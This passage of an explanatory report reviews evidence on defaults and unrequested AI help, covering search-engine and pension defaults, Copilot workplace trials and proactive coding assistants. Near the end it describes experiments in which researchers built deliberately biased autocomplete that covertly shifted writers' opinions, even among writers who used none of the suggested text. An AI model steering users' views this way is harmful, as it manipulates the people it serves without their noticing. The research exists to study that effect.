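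| Aggressive deceptive patterns | Further screens, some with a forced wait, stood between the person and refusal | 41.9% |

The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one more than doubled acceptances relative to the control, without a comparable backlash. People with less education were especially susceptible to the mild version. A company that wants sign-ups without complaints would do best with mild pressure, which may be one reason "maybe later" buttons are so common. The experiment concerned a single decision about an unfamiliar service, so we can't infer from it how many people would have kept the plan.

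### Pensions and the long run

The best long-run evidence comes from American workplace pensions, known as 401(k) plans. Early studies found that far more employees joined when their employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. White and colleagues report that in one of those studies, 86% of new employees joined under automatic enrolment, compared with about half without it. Many governments and employers have since adopted the policy.

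Enrolling more people in a savings plan does not necessarily raise saving by much. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic savings policies between 2005 and 2011. The policies covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and that automatic escalation, which increases an employee's contribution each year unless the employee objects, raised it by 0.2% of income.

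Those gains are small. The average effect of the automatic policies across all nine firms was also 0.6% of income, whereas a calculation like those in the early studies would have put it at 2.6%. Choi and colleagues, some of whom wrote those early studies, give four reasons for the difference.

The employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up. Many joined later or raised their contributions on their own, while automatically enrolled colleagues tended to stay longer at the low rate their employer had chosen.

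When scheduled increases in their contributions came due, many people also refused them. Earlier work had suggested that about 85% would accept the increases, but in a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43% had their contributions go up on the first scheduled date, and only 29% on the third.

The remaining two reasons concern people who change jobs. Some left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Departing employees also withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash, which undid much of the increase in savings from the default.

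The estimate covers only nine firms and assumes that people who leave join a similar employer and behave the same way there. But the main lesson, that early comparisons can overstate a default's lasting effect, applies well beyond pensions. Most earlier studies had looked at people who stayed with the firm, often early in their employment, when the gap between the groups was widest. An AI vendor could make the same mistake by comparing usage a month after launch. If the officer's colleagues in another department start with the assistant off and half of them turn it on by the following spring, the default will have affected when people adopted it much more than whether they did.

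### Moving people from Google to Bing

Search engines are a closer comparison, because people use them many times a day and can switch for free. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American computer users from an online survey panel in the spring of 2024. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who searched regularly, had one clear main search engine and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start.

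The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups.

| Group | What happened | Bing's share of searches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Participants saw instructions about bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search | About 1% |
| Active choice | Participants had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it | 2.5% |
| Default change | Participants could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and heard nothing more about it afterwards | 40% |
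| Switch bonus | Participants could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice | 22% |

These percentages include people who turned the money down.

When asked to choose, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, which suggests that very few were using Google merely because they had never got round to leaving it. Bing had far fewer users, but 14% of them switched to Google when asked, so a larger share of Bing users seems to have stayed with the default despite preferring the alternative.

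The default-change group behaved very differently. About 81% took the $10, and they had to use Bing for only two days before they could go back to Google. Yet they still did 66% of their searches on Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

Allcott and colleagues later asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why they did. Of these, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. The default had introduced some people to a search engine they liked, but others had kept it without choosing to.

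The switch-bonus group shows how much trying Bing mattered. In that group, 58% of Google users switched to Bing for two weeks in return for $10. When the payment ended and they had to choose again, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. People willing to switch for $10 were presumably less attached to Google, but that can't explain the whole result, because Bing also did far better across the entire group than under active choice. Among those who stayed with Bing and answered the later survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

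Many people had only weak preferences between Google and Bing. Offering $1 gave Bing 31% of searches during the two weeks. Offering $25 raised its share to 74%, with about a quarter of searches staying with Google.

For some participants in the switch-bonus group, the extension also reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without telling them. They rated Bing lower as a result, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, although the data are consistent with a fall of up to nine points. People may keep using a default even after they notice it has become worse.

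### Effort, inattention and learning

To separate the reasons for staying, Allcott and colleagues built a model of how people choose between a default and an alternative. In simplified notation, the share of people who have left the default is:

*s* = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*q* − *c*)

Here *φ* is the share of people who never think about the choice, *q* is how much better people believe the alternative is (negative if they think it is worse), and *c* is the cost of switching, spread over the time they will use the new option. *S* is the share of people whose personal attachment to the default is too weak to outweigh the difference between *q* and *c*. If *φ* is 34%, at most 66% of people will ever switch, even if everyone would prefer the alternative.

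The researchers estimate each part by comparing groups in the experiment. Active choice removes both effort and inattention, but it hardly changed what Google users did. Few of them wanted Bing anyway, so inattention could not have made much difference for them, and the researchers conclude that the cost of switching must be tiny, which they put at 0.4 cents per two weeks. They estimate inattention by comparing the default-change and switch-bonus groups. People in both had tried Bing, but only the switch-bonus group had to choose again afterwards. From the gap between the groups, they estimate that 34% of people are permanently inattentive (range 20% to 41%).

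Learning here means the effect of two weeks with Bing on people's later choices. Before trying Bing, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have wanted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and afterwards $2.99. Even this 21-cent drop was enough to change the choices of many people who had been close to indifferent.

Together, the estimates imply that if every Chrome user started with Bing, 34 out of 100 would stay because they never thought about it. Of the other 66, about 12 would try Bing and prefer it, and 54 would go back to Google. If the inattentive people have the same tastes as everyone else, about six of the 34 would also prefer Bing. So roughly 18 of the 46 people on Bing, or 39%, would prefer it. That is close to the 38% in the survey, even though the researchers did not use the survey answers to fit the model. The match may be partly luck, since the people in the experiment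 had agreed to try Bing for money.

The very low switching cost, 0.4 cents, is the least trustworthy estimate outside the experiment, because the researchers led people to the right settings page and told them what to do there. They also note that participants probably didn't sign up on computers managed by an employer, so the experiment may understate how hard it is to change a default set by an institution. The switching cost is much higher for someone who has to file a support ticket to remove an AI button.

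### Asking people later

Allcott and colleagues used the model to simulate several policies for the American desktop market, where Google has about 89% of searches and Bing has the rest. Showing a choice screen when someone installs Chrome would lower Google's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would lower it by 39 points, but would cost users an average of $73 a year each, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

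A delayed choice screen would do better. Everyone would start with Bing, and the browser would ask them to choose a search engine after two weeks. By then they would know what Bing was like, and those who disliked it would not have to remember to switch. Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points, and users would on average be no worse off. Nobody has tested the policy in this form. The switch-bonus group comes closest, but its members had agreed to the trial and received money for it.

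Early choice screens may also be more useful than the 1.3 points suggest. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) studied the browser choice screens that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires on phones. It estimates that, from 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android phones than it would otherwise have been. The screen appeared on both new and existing iPhones but mainly on new Android phones, which could explain the gap.

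The two results can be reconciled. Active choice also more than doubled Bing's share among Google users, from 0.7% to 1.9%. That is a big gain for a small rival, but it barely affects the market leader.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that should help show whether the findings on search engines hold on phones. Nine of its fifteen conditions use iPhones, which Allcott and colleagues could not include. Some participants have to choose from a list of search engines, and in two versions Google comes last or is missing. Others run a small program that automatically makes DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, their default. This is closer to a vendor switching on an assistant than the earlier experiment was, because participants there changed the setting by hand. Kandula and colleagues also check back after a delay to see whether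 the changes last. They published the design while they were still collecting data, so the study does not yet confirm or contradict the findings on Bing.

### From search engines to writing assistants

Some of this probably carries over to AI assistants. Many office workers will have no firm opinion about automatic drafting, like the many people who would switch search engines for a dollar, and a default can easily sway such people. It should have less effect on those with strong views. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and decisions, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge was disclosed.

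The 34% figure for people who never thought about their search engine is a poor guide to how many would overlook an assistant. Search engines are easy to forget because their results pages look much alike. The officer will almost certainly notice the grey paragraphs, because they appear every time she opens a letter. But she could go years without noticing an assistant that writes up meetings in the background, or a change in which company's model handles her text.

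Staying with a default also means something different in each case. People whose default search engine is Bing use Bing whenever they search from the address bar, and an employee who stays in a pension plan saves money every month without doing anything. The officer, however, can leave the assistant switched on and ignore it. Even if a vendor found that 95% of customers never turned its assistant off, almost nobody might be using it. To learn whether workers who have an assistant keep using it, researchers need records of their work.

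The largest difference is that an assistant may change what its user can do. In the search model, people learn how good Bing is by trying it, while Google stays as good as it was. Allcott and colleagues also considered a version in which people who use Bing become less accustomed to Google. This made little difference to market shares and slightly reduced the value of a delayed choice screen. But people who have lost the habit of using Google can presumably regain it quickly. If the officer gets out of the habit of writing difficult letters, she becomes worse at writing them herself, and it may take her a long time to recover the skill.

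This affects when a vendor should ask users whether to keep the assistant. A delayed choice screen would suit a drafting assistant quite well, because the officer already knows how to write without one and only needs to learn what its drafts are like. She could compare the two fairly after two weeks, but if the vendor waited two years, she might keep the assistant partly because she now found the letters hard to write herself.

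## Do workers who are given an assistant keep using it?

Most office workers who get an AI assistant try it, but far fewer use it every week. The best evidence comes from Microsoft, whose software logs when people use Copilot and how long they spend on email, meetings and documents. Several governments have also run trials, relying on either logs or what staff remembered.

### A lottery for licences

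*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Copilot licences were scarce, and each firm could buy at most 300. Firms that joined agreed to assign at least 50 of them by lottery, with at least two workers in the pool for every lottery licence. Half of the 7,137 workers who took part received Copilot, and the rest kept their existing software. Microsoft asked the firms to keep this arrangement for six months, and most did.

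Using the assistant was optional, and more than 90% of the workers who won access in the lottery tried it at least once. The share who used it in a given week peaked at 55% when they first got access, then fell gradually to around 37%, where it stayed for the last two months. Anyone who used it even once, for example to summarize a meeting, counted as a user for that week.

Most licence holders used Copilot in some weeks but not others, so the split between 37% and 63% doesn't separate loyal users from people who had given up. Only 1.6% used it every week, 10% never used it, and the median worker used it in 39% of weeks. Holidays will account for some of the gaps, but many people must have started using the assistant and then stopped.

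Unlike a default search engine, Copilot at that time mostly had to be prompted, so workers had to remember to use it each time. Of the three programs the researchers studied closely, people used it most in Teams, where it can summarise a meeting or recap the last ten minutes, followed by Outlook and then Word.

Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, and the company's marketing team recruited the firms, which is a reason to treat the estimates of time saved with caution. The usage figures are less of a concern because they are unfavorable to Microsoft.

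### Hours in the inbox

Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Receiving a licence cut this by 1.3 hours, an average that includes people who never opened Copilot. Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on regular users, meaning those who used it in at least half the weeks. In simplified form, the calculation is:

effect on regular users = effect of receiving a licence ÷ extra share of workers who became regular users because of it

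The published figures imply that this extra share was about 36%, and 1.3 divided by 0.36 gives the reported saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. This method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so the true figure for them is lower if people who used Copilot once a month also saved a little time.

How the researchers measured email time matters even more. They counted a worker as still on email until 15 minutes had passed without opening a message, so ten minutes on a spreadsheet between two emails counted as email. Workers who began checking mail in fewer sittings would seem to save time even if they read no faster, and Copilot users did group their email this way. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered 56 of the firms and measured only the time people spent reading messages. By that measure, a licence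 saved 12 minutes a week, and people who used Copilot saved about half an hour. The saving on email as a whole is probably more than half an hour, since that figure leaves out writing replies, but less than 3.6 hours.

Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. Time in Word did not clearly change either. Regular users finished documents with several contributors about 25% sooner, cutting the average from twelve days to nine, but there was no clear gain for documents they wrote alone.

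Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change how she handles her own inbox, but can shorten meetings only if everyone agrees. The median worker in the study had only one close colleague with a licence. Two years later, Kemp (2026) reported a similar pattern for the polling firm Gallup in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort.

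None of this measures reliance directly. Microsoft's logs recorded that a worker had used Copilot but not what she wrote, so the researchers couldn't tell whether she sent Copilot's draft, rewrote it or threw it away.

### What governments counted as use

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (UK Government Digital Service, 2025) reports on a trial with 20,000 employees of 12 public organisations in the last three months of 2024. One of the 12, the Department for Business and Trade, gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random, according to its own report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

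Australia's federal government had tried Copilot earlier that year with about 5,765 licences, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. The Australian Treasury reported on its own trial in *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025).

| Trial | Basis | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 firms (Dillon and colleagues) | Logs | Used at least once in the week | About 37% in the last two months |
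| Department for Business and Trade | Logs | Used at least once in the week | 64% on average |
| Department for Business and Trade | Logs | Used at least once on a working day | 30% on average |
| UK cross-government (Government Digital Service) | Logs | Used at least once in the past 30 days | About 80% |
| Australian federal government (iTnews) | Staff reports | Used "a few times a week" or less | Two-thirds |
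| Australian Treasury | Staff reports | Used 2–3 times a week or less | Most participants |

The British figures of 80%, 64% and 30% may describe much the same behaviour. The 80% "adoption rate" includes anyone who clicked at least once a month. At the Department for Business and Trade, licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day.

Weekly use in the department's trial was still well above the level in Microsoft's experiment. The product was newer in 2023, the department's trial was half as long, and most of its participants had asked for a licence. Comparing these volunteers with the 30% chosen at random could have shown how much volunteering mattered, but Microsoft's dashboard gave the department only totals. The overall figure of 64% using Copilot in a typical week would fit equal use by both groups, but it would also fit 75% of volunteers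 and only about 38% of staff chosen at random, almost the same as in the 66 firms.

The Australian trials offer some reasons for low use. Treasury staff had little training and little time to learn, and they expected more than Copilot could do. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports that by the end of the 14 weeks, about a quarter of the 218 participants said they used it frequently. iStart's *Treasury Copilot trial* reports that some became discouraged by its performance and stopped using it.

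Another reason is that some workers forget the assistant is there. Participants in the federal trial said this happened often because the interface did not make it obvious that Copilot was in their programs, according to IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings*. This gives some support to Microsoft's argument for a more visible button, at least for people who had agreed to try Copilot.

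Workers may also want to keep an assistant they rarely use. Only a third of the federal participants used Copilot daily, but The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* reports that more than 80% of the 827 who answered the question wanted to continue after the trial. They weren't paying for it, and one good meeting summary a week may be enough reason to keep it. So a vendor can't infer from low use that people would switch the assistant off.

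### Minutes saved, as staff remember them

The best-known result of the British trial is that Copilot saved people 26 minutes a day. That number comes from a survey, not from logs. Participants chose one of several ranges, the lowest being less than five minutes and the highest more than an hour, and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

The 7,115 people who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than those who did not. Only 2% of them said they had never used it, whereas in the logs about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the past 30 days. The two figures measure different things, since someone who tried Copilot in October and then stopped would count as a user in the survey, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

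The Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and guessing how long it would have taken without. Its evaluators then corrected the results by counting the time as lost if a person threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was there. Staff chosen at random held about 30% of the licences but returned only 18% of the diaries, so these results also overrepresent volunteers.

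The evaluators also watched six people work with Copilot and five without. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the Copilot users took longer over data analysis in Excel and did it less accurately, although the diaries had suggested a possible time saving. Eleven people are too few to settle how useful Copilot is in Excel, but the result is a reason to doubt that workers can judge their own time savings well. The department found no evidence that saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement.

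Logs don't depend on workers' memory, but Dillon and colleagues could see only what happened in Microsoft's programs. If a worker spent an hour less in Outlook but used that hour to fix a bad summary outside those programs, it would still look like an hour saved.

### Use in 2026

These trials are old by AI standards, and use has grown since. In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's survey results page, *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, the shares were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

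*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national survey in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. Workers spent 6.3% of all working hours using it. If users and non-users work similar hours, users spent about 14% of their working week on it, or more than half a day.

Because of this growth, the 37% figure may not reflect how many people would use today's assistants each week. But neither survey isolates assistants inside office programs, and both include many people who rarely sit at a desk. They also report only the share of workers using AI at each date, so they don't show whether earlier users kept using it. That share can rise even when many people stop, as long as more people start. Measuring retention would require following the same workers and recording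 when they stopped using the assistant or turned it off.

### The employer's part

In Microsoft's experiment, average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. All the firms had bought the same product, so the vendor's design can hardly explain a gap that wide. The firm a person worked for accounted for about 26% of the variation in use between individuals, compared with 12% for their previous habits with email, meetings and documents, and less than 5% for their industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management made much of the difference, but they had no data on either.

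Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption, but a survey of this kind can't establish that. Managers may encourage AI where their teams already like it, and employees who like it may be more likely to describe their manager as supportive. Interviews at the Department for Business and Trade also suggested, anecdotally, that staff were less likely to use Copilot if colleagues and line managers had doubts about it.

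People also take up AI that nobody has installed for them. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in occupations where AI chatbots could be useful. Dillon and colleagues cite their work in two reports for the share who had used ChatGPT on the job by the end of 2023. The first report gives 27%, and the second gives 41%, citing a later Danish paper. Even 27% is striking, because workers had to seek out ChatGPT on a separate website. In follow-up work, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours worked.

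Encouragement to use an assistant can turn into pressure, and usage logs don't show which of the two led a worker to use it. Suppose the housing officer's council decides that 80% of staff should use Copilot every week and asks managers to chase the rest. She could meet the target by requesting a summary of one email each Friday and never reading it. Both the council and Microsoft would record her as a regular user.

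### A licence is not a default

None of these studies randomised the default. Microsoft's experiment randomised who received a licence, and the Department for Business and Trade chose some licence holders at random but didn't vary their settings. A direct test would give everyone the same licence and randomise whether their word processor starts drafting automatically.

A licence could affect use more or less than a default does. Employers tend to announce a licence and perhaps offer training, so workers know their employer hopes they will use it, while a default may appear overnight with no explanation. But workers can ignore a Copilot licence, whereas they have to act to get rid of automatic drafting. The workers in Microsoft's experiment were also unusual, though it is hard to say whether that made them more or less likely to use Copilot. Their firms were eager to try it early, but Dillon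 and colleagues say most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the lottery.

Even so, the results are evidence against the strongest version of the worry about defaults, that giving people an assistant is enough to make them depend on it. In a typical week near the end of the experiment, more than six in ten licence holders didn't use Copilot at all. People who get their work done for weeks without an assistant don't depend on it in any ordinary sense.

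Most workers who were given the assistant by default did not go on to use it steadily. Some had forgotten it was there, and others had tried it and found it inadequate. These results are also awkward for vendors, because if the default merely introduced people to a tool they would value, most of them should have kept using it.

An average can also hide a dependent minority. If one licence holder in twenty had become dependent, the weekly usage figures would look much the same. In the British survey, 63% of respondents believed their productivity would fall without Copilot, and 82% did not want to return to working without it. The survey cannot show whether these respondents simply find Copilot useful or have lost some of their ability to manage without it.

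The evidence is weakest for assistants like the officer's, which start without being asked. Most of the workers who gradually stopped using Copilot did so by not asking it for anything. The officer can't stop using hers that way, because she has to decide what to do with the grey paragraphs each time they appear.

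## Does unrequested help change what people accept and write?

Unrequested help does change what people accept and write, though few experiments have compared it directly with help on request. Programmers who receive suggestions without asking use many of them and usually like them, until they come too often. Writers who see suggestions can shift their opinions even if they accept none of the text. But some harms that people blame on unrequested help, such as keeping a draft with a mistake in it, also occur when people ask for the draft.

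### Reading before thinking

Suppose the housing officer has to tell a tenant that the repair of a leaking window will wait another month. With on-request assistance, she first decides what the letter must do. Perhaps it should apologise, give a date and say whom to ring if the leak gets worse. If she then asks for a draft, her request will include some of those decisions, and she can check the draft against what she wanted.

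Automatic drafting reverses the order. She reads three paragraphs before she has decided anything, and then considers whether they will do.

The paragraphs may anchor her judgement, keeping it close to the first version she saw. If the draft opens with the council's repairs policy, she may improve the opening's wording without considering whether the tenant needs it. A wrong date is easier to spot than a missing phone number that she hasn't yet thought of including.

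The draft also interrupts her. She has to stop thinking about the window, read the text, judge it and find her place again. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which programmers spent significant time rebuilding their train of thought after each interruption.

On the other hand, she doesn't have to notice that she needs help or work out how to ask for it. This is an advantage, because people often don't ask. As Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, studies of online surveys have often found that fewer than 10% of respondents use optional explanations of the questions.

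Finally, accepting a draft takes much less effort than writing a letter. Let *D* be how good the draft is and *O* how good her own letter would be, and let *r* be the effort of reading and accepting the draft and *w* the effort of writing. If she measures all four in minutes of her time, she will keep the draft when:

*O* − *D* < *w* − *r*

If writing a letter takes her ten minutes and reading a draft takes one, she will accept a draft that is worse than the letter she would have written, unless the improvement is worth nine more minutes to her. This is overreliance, though it may be sensible for a routine letter. Skimming the draft lowers *r* but is riskier, because she has to guess *D*.

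She faces the same trade-off with a draft she asked for, but the effort of getting the draft differs. When she has to ask, she spends effort *q* only on the share of letters, *p*, where she wants help. Automatic drafting interrupts her on every letter, and each interruption takes effort *i*, so it saves her effort only if *i* < *p* × *q*. If she wants help with one letter in ten, each interruption must take less than a tenth of the effort of asking.

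### Suggestions that programmers didn't ask for

Programming suits experiments on this question because researchers can run the finished code to see whether it works. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students each code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, which only answered questions, and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order.

The proactive assistants answered questions too, but they also offered suggestions when the student paused and immediately after a program failed. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore.

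| Version | How it worked | Increase in tests passed, compared with the chat | Students who preferred it to the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | Three at a time, at least 20 seconds apart | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | The same, plus a button that showed the change in the student's code | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | Five at a time, as little as five seconds apart | 11.6% | 47% |

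All three versions beat the chat, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the three. The preferences are clearer. Students passed more tests with persistent suggestions than with the chat. But fewer than half wanted to keep the suggestions, and many called the assistant distracting or annoying, which a vendor that looked only at output would have missed.

More suggestions didn't lead to more use. Students with the persistent version opened 9.5 suggestions per task and copied 2.1, while students with the calmer version opened 6.4 and copied 3.1, though these differences could be due to chance. The preview button made accepting a suggestion almost effortless, and students who had it tended to use it instead of copying code by hand. There was no sign that it helped them pass more tests.

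The comparison with the chat doesn't isolate the effect of unrequested help, because the proactive assistants could read the student's code and the chat could not. Students using the chat had to paste in or describe whatever they wanted help with, and one found it "pretty useless because it didn't have any of the context". The gain therefore combines the effects of offering help unasked and having access to the student's work. An on-request assistant that can read the open document might close much of the gap.

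Some of the benefit does seem to come from not having to ask. Students were told to write tests for their own code. On the tasks where this mattered most, 13.3% did so with the chat and 33.3% with a proactive assistant. Students also said the assistant raised problems they wouldn't have known to ask about. The officer might benefit in the same way if her assistant pointed out that she had left out a date.

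Chen and colleagues did not measure students' sense of control, but several students wanted to switch the suggestions off at times or choose how often they appeared, which they couldn't do in the experiment.

### The cost of interruption

In a smaller but better-controlled study, Pu and colleagues gave 18 computer science students three small projects, each with a different version of a programming assistant. All three versions used GPT-4 with the same basic instructions. One responded only to requests. The other two also sent messages and edited the student's code unasked, and one of these used a moving cursor to show what it was doing and kept conversations beside the relevant lines of code.

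| Version | Disruption, as rated by students (1–7) | Awareness of what the AI was doing (1–7) | Time to take in each AI response |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 1.56 | 6.56 | 34.5 seconds |
| Proactive, without a cursor | 4.61 | 4.17 | 19.8 seconds |
| Proactive, with a cursor | 3.78 | 5.44 | 18.7 seconds |

Both proactive versions were clearly more disruptive than help on request. Several students said the cursor reduced the disruption, and it may have, but the difference in ratings is small enough to be due to chance.

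Students spent over 40% less time reading each response from the proactive versions. Pu and colleagues suggest that well-timed help is easier to absorb, but the students may also have been reading less carefully. One described "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and half of the 18 settled into watching and reviewing while the AI did much of the coding. The time saved on reading did not clearly speed up the work overall. Students completed 50 of the 54 projects, in about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions.

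The proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Students took up the help or replied to it in 53% of cases, and ignored or overlooked it in 35%. In the remaining 12%, they turned to it, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it.

Timing made a large difference to whether students engaged with the help. They engaged with 73% of interventions that followed a change of several lines and 67% of those that came after they ran the program. Pauses were a poor time to intervene, because a student who had stopped typing was often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem alone first. An assistant like the officer's, which drafts when the page is blank, could likewise interrupt her while she is deciding what to say.

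Students had 18 of the 55 recorded disruptions (33%) while writing code they had already planned. This was more than at any other stage, but slightly below that stage's 38% share of exchanges with the AI. Debugging made up 26% of exchanges and only 7% of disruptions. By subtraction, more than half the disruptions must have come while students were analysing, designing or organising their code, which together made up only about 30% of exchanges. Help therefore seems to have been least welcome while students were working out what they wanted.

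The evidence on control is mixed. Survey responses about control did not differ significantly between versions, although a study of 18 people could easily miss a difference. In interviews, six students worried about relying too much on the AI and losing control. One felt they were "fighting against the AI", and another said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Four students, including one of those six, said they could still steer the work overall. Even the student who described fighting the AI wasn't attached to the code, and saw little difference between typing it and asking the AI to type it.

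### Guessing when someone needs help

If the problem is bad timing, software might solve it by detecting when a person is stuck. Liu and colleagues tried this with 32 people answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as how a turbocharger works. Electrodes on two fingers measured how well the skin conducted electricity, which changes with stress and effort, and the software tracked hesitant mouse movements. When the software's estimate of mental strain crossed a threshold, it displayed a box offering help. People who accepted could select any words in the question for a language model to explain.

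Each person answered three blocks of 20 questions, in random order. Each block used a different rule for adjusting the threshold. The well-timed rule made offers more likely after the system had missed a chance to help, and less likely after the person turned one down. A second rule did the reverse, and a third changed the threshold at random.

People accepted 68% of offers under the well-timed rule, 39% under the reversed rule and 44% under the random one. They answered 62%, 51% and 55% of the questions correctly, respectively. The number of offers didn't differ significantly between the rules, so the improvement seems to come from offering help when people wanted it. People also rated the well-timed version higher on dependability, a scale that includes whether the user feels in control.

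People got 41% right in an opening block without help, and scored higher with help even when it was badly timed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the block without help always came first. Every version offered help without being asked, so the experiment cannot show whether a help button would have worked as well.

The method would also be hard to use in an office assistant. Its rule for timing help well depended on whether each answer was right, and a word processor cannot determine whether the officer's letter is right. Even with that information and the sensors, the system's assessment matched people's own reports of needing help only 61% of the time.

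Thirty of the 32 said the offers did not disrupt their work, unlike the students whose code the AI edited. The tasks were very different, but the form of the help probably mattered too. Liu and colleagues' system asked before explaining anything, and a person can refuse an offer without first reading a draft.

Well-timed help may encourage a different kind of reliance, in which people leave it to the software to decide when they need help. Most participants (22) liked having the system decide when to step in, and only three wanted more control over it. But within a session of about an hour, some began to expect help and grew frustrated when none appeared. "I kept waiting for it," one said of a block with fewer offers.

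### Suggestions that shift opinions

Autocomplete can also influence people who don't notice anything wrong. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own views.

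Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that using a biased assistant doubled the likelihood that someone's paragraph would take the assistant's side. In the survey afterwards, these writers were also significantly more likely to give that opinion as their own. The experiment covered only one topic, on which many people may not have had firm views.

Williams-Ceci led a 2026 follow-up with Jakesch and others. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions biased towards one answer. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers had recorded the opinions of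 1,097 people weeks before the second experiment. Across four topics, the opinions of people who saw biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not change.

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift included people who used none of the suggested text, which is the most important result for default assistance. An acceptance rate would show no influence on these people. Even if the officer deletes every grey paragraph and writes her own letters, reading suggestions that repeatedly defend the council may affect how she sees the tenant's complaint.

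Warning people, before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Participants also tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. A small notice under the grey text saying that AI can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to protect the officer from this kind of influence.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that arguments shifted attitudes more when they appeared as suggestions during writing than when people saw the same arguments in a fixed list. Perhaps people read a list as someone else's case but treat a suggestion as a sentence they might write themselves. This comparison of two ways of showing text is the closest the research comes to isolating the effect of autocomplete. However, nobody in these experiments had to ask for the biased suggestions, so the results don't show whether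 a draft on request would have had less effect.

The researchers also made the assistants biased on purpose. Ordinary office software may be less biased, or biased in different directions on different days, and most office writing isn't about contested issues like the death penalty. The experiments show that suggestions can shift opinions, which is a reason to check what a default assistant tends to suggest, but they can't show how far any particular product has shifted its users' opinions. They also don't settle whether a provider that exploits this effect is manipulating people.

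### Suggestions that change a writer's style

Suggestions can also draw different writers towards the same style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States did writing tasks designed to bring out cultural practices and values. A random half got AI suggestions within the text, and the rest got none. With suggestions, Indian participants wrote in a more Western style. American participants gained more productivity, and Indian participants had to put in more effort for a similar benefit.

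How well a suggestion fits the writer's style helps explain both results. A phrase that suits an American writer can go straight into the text. If the same phrase is slightly wrong for an Indian writer, she has to either correct it, which takes effort, or accept it, which changes her style. Each difference may be too small to be worth correcting, but over a whole essay the accepted phrases can add up to a style she wouldn't have chosen.

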